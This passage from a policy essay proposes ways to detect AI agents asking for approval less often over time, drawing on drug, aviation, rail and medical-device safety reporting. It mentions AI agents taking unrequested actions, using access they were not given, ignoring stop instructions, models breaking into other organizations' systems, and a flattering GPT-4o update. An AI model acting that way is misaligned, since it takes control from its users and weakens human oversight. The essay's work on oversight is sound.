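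Software would have to find those cases, though, and it will sometimes flag innocent tasks. If it flags 1% of them, the counts become about 110 and 130. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one comparison in five. People should therefore read a sample of the flagged traces, with customers' consent, and ideally some unflagged ones to see what the software misses.

### Figures from other developers

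OpenAI has published data on its coding agent, Codex. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures mostly describe what people ask Codex to do. A programmer who hands over a day's work has chosen to delegate it, so the rise doesn't show that Codex does more without being asked.

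OpenAI has also studied its own researchers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The 46% measures capability in real work, where models seem to do much worse than in tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that task-horizon estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure at an 80% success rate, and 41 times Google's.

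A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. With that many sessions, a developer could easily publish approval and interruption rates for every release. But each developer chooses its own measures, so nobody can yet compare Claude Code's approval rate with Codex's.

### Who checks the developers' figures

A developer can choose flattering definitions, leave out awkward records or make a mistake. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts that it thought might involve internet access and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. It had mistakenly left a set of transcripts out of the scan. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered them while assembling material for METR and found a fourth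 incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

METR's reviews show that an outside reviewer's conclusions depend heavily on what the reviewer can see. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report used only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that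 Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That review assessed catastrophic risk, but the lesson also applies to everyday approvals. Someone who reads only a developer's summary can criticize the reasoning but can't tell whether the counts are complete.

METR has since gained much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six now work in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted. The article also quotes Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, who wants expert evaluators and repeatable tests as well as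 access.

Greater access led to sharper findings, but the public couldn't see much of the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but suggested that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance.

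Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She is right about loss of control, which has no settled measure, but approval rates are easier to verify. Once everyone had agreed on what counts as asking, an outsider with the records could take an afternoon to check a claim such as "The fifth release asked before installing software in 96% of cases."

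### Sending the question to the data

Sentinel's arrangement would suit that kind of claim. A custodian could write a program that counts how often the agent in each of this year's releases installed software without approval under the default settings. Each developer would run it and return the totals. Anthropic and OpenAI already analyze usage through automated systems meant to protect privacy, so this would be a modest technical step. Agreeing on a common format would be harder, since one product might record a single approval for a whole session and another might record fifty.

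Totals protect users better than traces do, but not perfectly. Suppose a custodian asks for a count from all hospitals, then from all hospitals outside Ohio. If the developer has only one hospital customer in Ohio, subtracting the second count from the first reveals that hospital's count. To prevent this, the custodian would have to withhold small numbers and review questions together rather than one at a time. But withholding small numbers would also hide rare behavior. Anthropic's study, for example, excluded kinds of activity that only a few customers engaged in.

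Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A competitor wouldn't learn much about training a model from an approval rate. The number of tasks could reveal how fast a product is growing, so the custodian could publish the rate and keep that number confidential.

The main difficulty is ensuring that the answers are honest. The insurers that answer the FDA's questions don't make the drugs, whereas an AI developer would be answering questions about its own product. Running the query where the data is held protects the data but doesn't prove that the answer is true. An outside evaluator should have the right to inspect the developer's records and rerun the program. The custodian could also open ordinary customer accounts, run tasks whose outcomes it already knew, and check that the totals included those tasks.

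Large firms that deploy agents could act more like Sentinel's insurers if they kept their own logs. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, lists cloud hosts, companies that build AI applications, and users among the sources of such information. Britain's statistics office already receives anonymized payment data from card companies, so commercial secrecy needn't rule out sharing. But Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, and they mention arguments for monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. Starting with those businesses seems sensible. It would cover much of the use that matters for drift without touching private conversations, although it would miss agents that people run on their own computers.

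### What the records leave out

The FDA can use Sentinel only to answer questions that someone has thought to ask. It asked about dabigatran because it had received reports of bleeding, and the jet operators counted skipped checks because seven people had died. A developer could publish accurate figures on software installations and never notice that its agent had begun sending messages to colleagues in the user's name. If one programmer reported this, the custodian could add the behavior to the next query and learn whether it happened once or on one task in 500.

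Reports also explain otherwise ambiguous numbers. If automatic approval at one company jumps from 20% to 70% of sessions in a week, the records will show the date and the settings, but it may take an employee's report to explain that a manager had told everyone to stop reading the prompts.

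## From a warning to a change in the product

In July 1999, fifteen reports were enough to halt use of a vaccine across the United States. By contrast, the FAA left a helicopter route near Washington's Reagan airport in place until a collision in January 2025 killed 67 people, even though instruments had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there.

### Fifteen reports about a vaccine

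The FDA licensed RotaShield, Wyeth's infant vaccine against rotavirus, on August 31, 1998. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhea and at the time put about 50,000 American children in the hospital each year. In the trials, five of the 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, compared with one of the 4,633 infants in the control group. That difference could easily have been chance, but the package insert listed the condition as a possible reaction, and the FDA made Wyeth fund a follow-up study at Kaiser Permanente, a health network in California.

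Doctors, parents and manufacturers report suspected vaccine reactions to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By June 2, 1999, VAERS had ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, compared with four after all other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to the CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. The CDC asked Kaiser for its data, started two larger studies and alerted its vaccine advisers on June 17. By early July there were 15 reports.

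The number of reported cases did not by itself show that the vaccine was causing harm. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the normal rate 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition within a week of a dose. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compares that figure with 11 reported cases, slightly fewer than chance would produce. But the CDC knew that many cases go unreported, and the timing looked suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 fell ill after the first of the three doses. Early data from Kaiser and Minnesota also suggested a link, though Kaiser's figure for the week after vaccination depended on a single baby.

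On July 16 the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine anyway. It expected better data within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm. Wyeth stopped distribution the same day.

The larger studies confirmed the link. One compared 429 infants who had had the condition with 1,763 who had not, and found that it was 37 times as likely three to seven days after a first dose. The other used the records of 463,277 children and found a figure of 30. The confidence intervals were wide, from roughly 10 to more than 100, but both were well above 1, the value that would mean no link. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants who received it. Wyeth withdrew every lot on October 15, according to FDA (1999), and the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation a week later.

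By the end of the year VAERS had 112 reports, all of illnesses that began before mid-August. Many of the later reports probably described earlier cases that doctors sent in only after hearing about the suspension. Waiting for 100 reports before acting might have taken the CDC a very long time.

It is less obvious that permanent withdrawal was right. With about 4 million births a year, vaccinating every American infant would have caused roughly 360 to 800 bowel obstructions annually and prevented most of the 50,000 hospital stays for rotavirus. The advisers acknowledged in CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* that their decision might not suit countries where the disease did more harm. Rotavirus then killed about 600,000 young children a year worldwide, but only 20 to 40 in the United States.

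### What a drug regulator can do

Withdrawal is the last of several options. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* describes what can follow once the agency has evaluated a signal:

- It finds no link between the drug and the risk, and takes no action.
- It gathers more data.
- It requires a change to the label.
- It requires a risk management program, with conditions on how doctors prescribe the drug or how patients take it.
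- The drug's marketing is suspended or the drug is withdrawn.

The fourth option lets a dangerous but useful drug stay on the market. Thalidomide is sold in the United States today, mainly for a blood cancer, under a program that requires pregnancy tests for women who could conceive.

The FDA keeps each potential signal on a public list until the agency has evaluated it and either acted or decided that it doesn't need to. An AI custodian should keep a similar list so that anyone could see which warnings about an agent were still unresolved.

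### What the ASRS can do

The ASRS has none of these powers. When its analysts notice a hazard in a report, they can send an alert bulletin if it is urgent or a "For Your Information" notice if it is less urgent. They raise some of these in a monthly teleconference with the FAA.

By the end of 2023, the ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. The rate fell from about one bulletin for every 11 reports in the system's first quarter of operation to about one alert for every 600 from 2014 to 2023. A low rate isn't necessarily a failure, since many reports describe a pilot's own mistake and leave nobody to alert, and several reports may concern the same faulty sign. Still, a pilot who files a report shouldn't expect it to lead directly to a repair.

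A 2023 notice concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but agreed that the markings could be hard to make out in bad weather. It said it would repaint and enlarge an "X" on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots wouldn't mistake a closed area for one in use. A compliance inspection would have found nothing wrong. NASA lists this among its successes based on the airport's reply, and gives no figure for how many alerts lead to a completed repair.

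An alert works best when the recipient can fix the problem easily and has no reason to resist, as with repainting an "X". A developer would have more reason to resist an alert asking it to restore approval prompts that its customers found annoying.

### Thousands of close encounters near Reagan airport

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter had been following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River with a maximum altitude of 200 feet, but it was at about 278 feet when the aircraft collided. Even at 200 feet, a helicopter on the route could pass only 75 feet below an airplane approaching one of the runways.

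The danger was on record in several places. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the board's analysis, which includes these figures:

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | About 18 close calls with helicopters a year | February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Airliners' collision-avoidance systems | About 15 instructions a month to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 |
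| FAA risk-detection software | 390 encounters a month between airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 |
| FAA radar data for two helicopter routes | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 |

The risk-detection software recorded 15,214 encounters, according to FlightGlobal. The airport had 944,179 commercial operations in the same period, according to Homendy in The Daily Beast's *Terrifying Toll of Near Misses Before DC Plane Crash That Killed 67*. That is about one encounter for every 62 takeoffs or landings. Most were not near collisions, but they showed how often controllers were relying on pilots to see and avoid each other. Price (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded its altitude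 limits at least once.

The FAA had the radar data but hadn't used it to track close encounters or helicopters flying too high. Its software also flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025 for staff to review. The reviewers mostly checked for broken rules and classified none of the events as a near midair collision. No standard definition existed for how close was too close, so nobody could say when the number of encounters had become unacceptable.

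After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and they made further proposals in later years. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors didn't adopt the idea. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, partly because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

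The NTSB's account of how the risk grew closely resembles autonomy drift. Helicopter crews routinely asked to keep clear of airplanes by eye, and controllers routinely agreed. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered a traffic warning before he had seen the airplane, if he knew it was far away. Nothing went wrong, so the habit spread, and the board found a "drift in operating practices" among controllers and crews. Users do much the same thing when, after approving dozens of an agent's requests, they approve the next one without reading it.

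In 2023 the control tower also stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they had one controller handle both helicopters and airplanes. One controller was handling both on the night of the collision. The NTSB thought dropping the log made supervisors less likely to weigh the risks. An AI developer that loosens an approval setting should have to record the date and the reason.

A warning without legal force can work if it reaches people who can act on it. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners, and when one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

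### What was still undone in November 2026

The FAA closed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 soon after the collision. The NTSB later made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The FAA has to answer the recommendations but doesn't have to follow them, and the board then grades its answers, as Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* explains. The board grades an answer "unacceptable" if the FAA disagrees with the recommendation, offers an inadequate substitute or takes too long.

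In September 2026 the NTSB graded 11 of the FAA's 33 answers to its safety recommendations "unacceptable". Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reports that the FAA had not agreed to require equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. The board found in a simulation that such equipment could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. In November Congress was still negotiating a law that would require the equipment, according to Ryan (2026), in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

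That month a National Academies committee, which Congress had asked to study the airspace, reported that some of the hazards remained. According to the helicopter chart, controllers will assign pilots an altitude. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that controllers assigned none during four days of operations in mid-November. The FAA had also inserted the word "should" before every altitude on the chart, which in its usage makes the altitude optional, but the altitudes were binding under the Army's 2007 agreement with the FAA. No standard set the width of the routes.

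The committee also found that the FAA hadn't consistently checked whether its corrections reduced the risk, according to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*. GovAI's proposal that AI developers verify their repairs targets the same weakness. If a developer says it has restored an approval prompt, the custodian should rerun the old tests before removing the warning from its list.

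### Selected lessons or raw reports

Publishing warnings makes them harder to ignore, but the two older systems publish very different things. The ASRS chooses reports that teach something, removes identifying details and prints excerpts in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter it has published since 1979. In 2023 the newsletter had more than 33,000 email subscribers. A pilot can learn from a clear account of one mistake without knowing how common it is, but readers can't tell from the selected reports whether a problem is growing.

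The FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System, launched on March 11, 2026, publishes reports in real time, whereas the agency used to release them quarterly. The FDA, which handles about 6 million reports a year, expects fewer freedom of information requests as a result. Outside researchers can now spot a cluster of reports weeks earlier and ask the agency how it is responding. If the FAA had published reports of close encounters as they happened, a journalist or a worried pilot might have asked about Route 4 in the years before the collision. The NTSB now wants a public database of such encounters.

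However, people will treat unverified reports as facts. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says it is unclear how the FDA will check the credibility of reports that it publishes in real time. A doctor, James Laidler, once tested VAERS by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The system accepted the report, and staff later contacted him and removed it with his permission.

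The Covid vaccines led to more serious misuse of VAERS. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson used its figures to tell viewers that more than 3,000 Americans had apparently died after vaccination. The reports existed, but providers had to report deaths after these vaccines whatever the cause. Nearly 8,000 Americans die on an ordinary day, and the first people vaccinated included nursing home residents, so thousands would have died after vaccination even if the shots had contained only salt water. The RotaShield reports also had to be compared with the number of cases expected by chance, and the CDC published that comparison alongside them.

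For AI agents, the custodian should publish test results and usage rates for every release as soon as they are ready, because they include a denominator and don't expose anyone's private files. It should hold individual reports until a person has checked them, then publish a short summary that names the product and release. A fixed limit, perhaps 30 days, would keep checking from becoming an excuse for delay. For reports still unchecked by then, the custodian could publish only their number, labeled as unverified.

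### Who could make a developer change an agent

A custodian modeled on the ASRS could only ask a developer to change its product. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine developers that refuse. That power suits serious dangers, and the Commission would struggle to justify using it just because an agent asks for approval less often than it did a year ago. California's SB 53 doesn't let the state order changes to a model.

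In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could also hold developers to a published label, because it can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a label says that an agent asks before installing software and tests show that it often doesn't, the developer has made a false claim about its product, and the commission wouldn't need a new AI law to pursue it. Large customers also have leverage. A bank's contract could let it stay on the previous release, or stop paying, if approval requests fall below an agreed level.

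A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it very quickly once somebody decides to. OpenAI finished releasing the excessively flattering update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. Two days later it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the day after that it began restoring the earlier version. By comparison, the CDC took about six weeks to go from ten reports to a suspension, and Wyeth took another three months to withdraw the vaccine.

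Acting quickly has its own risks. A hurried change reaches every customer at once, and returning to an old release can reopen security holes that the new one had closed. Going back can also remove evidence of the fault, unless the developer keeps a working copy of the faulty release.

A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Wyeth could recall RotaShield because the unused vials were in clinics and had lot numbers. A developer that has released a model's weights often doesn't know who has copies, and people may have altered, renamed and passed on those copies. The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, and sites such as Hugging Face can take down the old version, but anyone who still has it can keep running it.

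Nobody can recall the weights of a downloaded model, but the model doesn't change until its owner changes it, so updates that nobody asked for can't change its behavior. The approval prompt also usually belongs to the software around the model. If that software updates automatically, its maker can restore the prompt.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

The FAA had plenty of numbers but no agreed threshold for acting on them. A developer facing a gradual rise in unrequested actions would have the same difficulty, and would also be tempted to decide that the latest figure is still acceptable. The developer should therefore agree on the thresholds with the custodian before seeing the results.

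The triggers shouldn't be too sensitive. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive are nuisance alerts. In the half hour before the Reagan collision, an alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Every alert also looked and sounded the same, however serious the conflict. If an AI custodian sent a developer fifty identical warnings a month, the developer would soon ignore them.

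The CDC's decision in July 1999 suggests how much evidence different changes should require. The agency paused the vaccine on weak evidence because a pause had few downsides and was easy to reverse, then waited for strong evidence before making the withdrawal permanent. Turning an approval prompt back on for a hosted agent is similar, so it shouldn't require proof of harm. Removing an agent that a hospital relies on should require much stronger evidence.

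A starting set of triggers might look like this. "Unrequested actions" are actions the agent took without asking, even though the label of an early reference release said it would not. Because the count always uses that early label, a developer can't lower it by rewriting later labels.

| Evidence | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Several credible reports of a new kind of unrequested action | The custodian reruns the task on the old and new releases | 5 working days |
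| Unrequested actions per 1,000 tasks have doubled since the reference release | The developer publishes an explanation and says whether it intended the change | 30 days |
| The rate has tripled | The developer restores the approval prompt by default until it has a tested repair | 7 days |
| Tests confirm that the agent uses access it was not given, or keeps working after a stop instruction | The developer disables the feature or returns to an earlier release | 24 hours |

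The exact numbers are judgment calls, and a trial year would probably change them. The second and third rows need a minimum rate, since a rise from one task in a million to two would hardly matter. They also need enough test tasks to rule out chance. If the rate grew by 20% with each release, it would double by the fourth update and triple by the seventh, so a developer that updates its agent monthly would have to explain the increase within about four months.

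A developer may have good reasons to make its agent more autonomous, and customers may want it to. The developer could then answer the second trigger by saying so, publishing a new label and asking the custodian to adopt a new reference release. The custodian should agree only if the developer has told customers plainly what the agent now does without asking, and it should keep the old reference in its published charts. The third trigger would still apply until the custodian agrees, which gives the developer a reason to announce the change before making it.

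The last row requires only one confirmed case of an agent ignoring a stop instruction, not a trend, because the user can then no longer correct anything else the agent does. The 24-hour deadline is realistic for a hosted product. For a downloaded one, the developer could meet it only by warning users and releasing a fix, and the firms running the agent would have to switch it off themselves.

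## What happened when other fields copied these systems

Hospitals and railroads copied the ASRS and had NASA hold some of their reports. Railroads have some evidence that this reduced derailments. Hospitals have collected far more reports but have found it much harder to show that patients became safer. For medical devices and automated cars, American regulators required companies to submit reports, as drug regulators do, but gradual change is hard to detect from those reports.

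### Hospitals collected many reports

Around 2000, American hospitals began adopting aviation's safety methods, including teamwork training, staff surveys and reporting without punishment. In 2005 Congress encouraged them to report errors to patient-safety organizations by protecting the reports from use in lawsuits. The FAA's circular doesn't give pilots this protection.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest medical system, made reporting compulsory in June 1997. Its employees recorded about 2,900 mistakes in the first 19 months, including some that led to 710 deaths, according to Relias Media's *Veterans Affairs report outlines high error rate*. In May 2000 the VA signed an agreement with NASA to create a second, voluntary system (Connell, 2002, *The NASA/VA Collaboration to Improve Patient Safety*). NASA modeled it on the ASRS and opened it to most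 VA facilities in 2002, alongside the VA's internal reporting, according to SpaceNews. The reasoning was the same as in aviation. NASA has no regulatory or enforcement interest in hospitals, so their staff can trust it with reports, according to the agency's *What is the PSRS?*

NASA could reuse the software and research behind the ASRS, but trust was harder to transfer. GAO's *VA Patient Safety Program* (2004) studied the VA's wider safety program at four facilities, using methods anthropologists use to study cultures. It concluded that the program could succeed only if staff stopped fearing punishment and came to trust one another. NASA's reporting system for the VA had been open nationwide for more than two years by then, so having an outside agency hold the reports had apparently not removed the fear.

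Pennsylvania's hospital reporting system received 315,418 reports in 2024, according to *Patient safety trends in 2024* (2025), about two and a half times as many as the ASRS now receives in a year. Total reports rose 9.5% from 2023, but reports of events causing high harm rose only 1.1%. The difference may be due to hospitals becoming more willing to report minor events, but the counts alone can't prove it.

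Thomas (2006), in *Aviation Safety Methods*, found accounts of hospitals fixing problems because of incident reports, but no study clearly showing that reporting systems reduced errors or harm. The lack of evidence is partly a measurement problem, because a hospital that encourages reporting will record more errors at first even if its care improves. Thomas also notes that, unlike aviation, health care employs many professions that train separately and has no equivalent of the FAA or the NTSB.

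Hospital staff also disagree about what counts as a near miss. If a nurse catches a wrong dose, one colleague may see a breakdown worth reporting and another may see proof that the checks work. Users of an AI agent could disagree in the same way. A programmer who refuses an agent's request to delete a folder may conclude that the approval prompt worked and never report the request.

Thomas noted that some hospital systems already had more reports than they could analyze. The safety researcher Carl Macrae criticized health care more strongly in 2016, arguing that it had concentrated on collecting reports and neglected the investigations that made them useful in aviation. Pennsylvania's 315,418 reports amount to more than 1,200 per working day, and a committee that can investigate ten a week gains little from receiving more.

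### Railroads tested whether reporting works

By 2002, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had seen no major fall in accidents caused by human error for a decade. Its records showed what had happened but not why, and railroad workers had good reasons to keep quiet. Managers usually disciplined workers who broke rules. Under a 1908 law, an injured worker's compensation also depends on how much the employer is to blame, so each side gains by blaming the other.

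The FRA responded with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which began with trials at four sites, on two freight railroads (Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific) and two passenger railroads (Amtrak and NJ Transit). A worker reports a close call to an outside body, now NASA, whose staff may phone for details before removing the names. They then send the report to a team at the worker's railroad, usually consisting of union representatives, managers and FRA inspectors. The team looks for causes and recommends corrections, and more senior managers decide whether to make them. The railroad agrees not to discipline workers for the kinds of events the program covers, whereas the ASRS doesn't protect pilots from discipline by their employers.

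*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed each site for about five years, using accident records, surveys and interviews. It didn't reveal which site was which.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports per 100 eligible workers | 1.4, later 0.9 | 0.75, later 0.45 | 0.6, later 0.8 | 3.1 |
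| Change in derailments | Down 41% (those caused by human error) | Down 30% (those caused by damaged switches) | Down 20%, not statistically significant | No effect |
| Comparison with an area outside the program | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| After the trial | Left | Stayed | Stayed | Left |

Site 2 shows most clearly how reporting could prevent an accident. A train that runs through a switch set the wrong way can damage the switch. Crews used to avoid discipline by repairing it themselves, often badly, and a later train could derail there. Once the program protected them, they told a supervisor, who sent someone qualified to fix it. Recorded switch failures rose, and some people at the railroad took this to mean that safety was getting worse.

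The percentages are less reliable than they look. Derailments fell by 32% at Site 4, but they fell by 40% in the areas outside the program that the evaluators checked. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison area. The evaluators could also split the data at a date when staff said safety had improved, which makes an improvement easier to find. The evidence is still better than anything Thomas found for hospitals, and Site 2's results held after the evaluators adjusted for unusually snowy winters.

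Site 4 received the most reports for its size and benefited least. Some workers there seem to have reported mainly to avoid discipline, and their reports lacked the detail needed to find causes. Managers introduced a harsher discipline policy during the trial, and local union members didn't help carry out corrections. An AI custodian shouldn't take a large number of reports as evidence that its system is working.

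Both freight railroads eventually left, including Site 1, which had the largest fall in derailments. Despite NASA's record in aviation, Site 1 objected to the agency's role and doubted that a national database would keep the railroad and its workers anonymous.

### The railroad system after its trials

The later evidence is weaker. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that only one of the railroads studied, New York's Metro-North, formally tracked its corrections and their effects on safety. Accident rates were only sometimes lower at participating railroads than at others, and other safety programs could explain the difference.

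The evaluators also classified 232 corrections that railroads had made. About 71% were administrative or symbolic, such as notices, signs and procedural changes, while 15.5% were engineering changes. The review teams could often put up a sign themselves but needed senior managers to approve anything expensive. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to respond to a report by adding a sentence to the user guide instead of changing the agent.

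Delay would be a problem too. NASA holds most railroad reports for at least 30 days so that it can match accounts of the same event and make the sender harder to identify. It passes on warnings about urgent hazards within about five days. A month's delay matters little for a badly placed signal, but an AI developer might have replaced the release described in the report by then.

In March 2023 all the largest freight railroads committed to joining the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of one railroad. Workers doubted the promises of confidentiality, partly because the company had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, and many reports lacked detail. Each terminal had its own review team. One team corrected outdated terminology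 at its own terminal but didn't pass the correction on, though its members thought other terminals probably had the same problem. United Airlines had likewise failed to pass on what it had learned before the crash of TWA Flight 514.

The rail system is still small. In a 2025 filing, NASA estimated that it would receive about 4,000 rail reports and 126,000 aviation reports a year, at a contract cost of roughly $3 million for each system. That comes to about $750 per rail report and $24 per aviation report. Airlines' own reporting programs forward 85% of the aviation reports electronically, which helps explain the volume. A new custodian of AI incident reports would probably start with a cost per report closer to the rail system's.

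### AI medical devices

The FDA already collects incident reports about AI medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper warns against concluding that these were bad products, since their makers may have reported more diligently.

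Much of the basic information was missing, more often than in reports about devices generally:

| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Some of the reported information was misleading. The database listed two deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor, but nothing in the reports indicated that the monitor was involved in either. One company reported an injury after its heart scan missed a problem, then found that an analyst had made the mistake and the software had worked correctly.

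Gradual loss of performance fits the form especially badly. Suppose a device estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and she turns out not to have it. The device may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should not have the disease. If it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but nobody could have seen that from a single patient. A device can also become less accurate without any change to its software, for example when a hospital starts using it on patients older than those in its training data.

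Doctors may stop looking at a device that has become useless without reporting it. Babic and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to check each device's performance and to tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in its training data or in how hospitals use it.

A reporting form designed for malfunctions would also miss a decline in how often an AI agent asks for approval, because a single task without a request doesn't prove that the agent is asking less often.

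Later counts don't suggest that the reports have become a reliable warning. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* analyzed 1,841 reports on AI devices filed up to July 2025. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, so at least a few of the recalled devices had no reported adverse event.

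### Algorithmovigilance

In 2021 the medical researcher Peter Embi proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" for a version of pharmacovigilance that deals with algorithms in health care. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, develop the idea by adapting five drug-safety practices:

- **Evaluation after approval.** Hospitals test the system again at other times and places, and study how it affects staff and patients.
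- **Case reports.** Anyone who comes into contact with the system can report a problem, including its version, the other software involved and the working conditions.
- **Standard terms.** Hospitals describe their data and models in the same way.
- **Tests of cause.** Investigators try to reproduce the error, then remove or change parts of the system to find which one is responsible.
- **Published warnings.** Staff and patients get documents listing known problems by seriousness and frequency.

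This is a proposal, so it has no results yet. But the FDA's device database is already a test of the second practice, and the results were poor. Better forms would help with missing dates and version numbers, but they wouldn't reveal a device that assigns everyone an 80% risk score. Only evaluation after approval could catch that, so it deserves most of the money among the five practices.

Published drug warnings would be a good model for AI agents. European drug leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, and "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. An agent's label could use the same bands for actions such as editing files unrelated to the task. If an action moved from "rare" to "common" over five releases, customers could see the change without understanding statistics.

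### Crashes of automated cars

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance software. The order applies if the software was running at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company can't avoid reporting by having the software hand control back to the driver at the last moment. An AI reporting rule could use a similar window to cover harm that appears shortly after an agent finishes its task.

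NHTSA's reporting mandate quickly produced data that companies probably wouldn't have volunteered. The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes with driver-assistance software, 273 of them involving Teslas, and 130 with more fully automated systems. But the order didn't require companies to report how many miles their cars had driven with the software on, so nobody could calculate a crash rate from the data. Many Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may hear about a crash only if a customer complains. Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless cars, so researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers.

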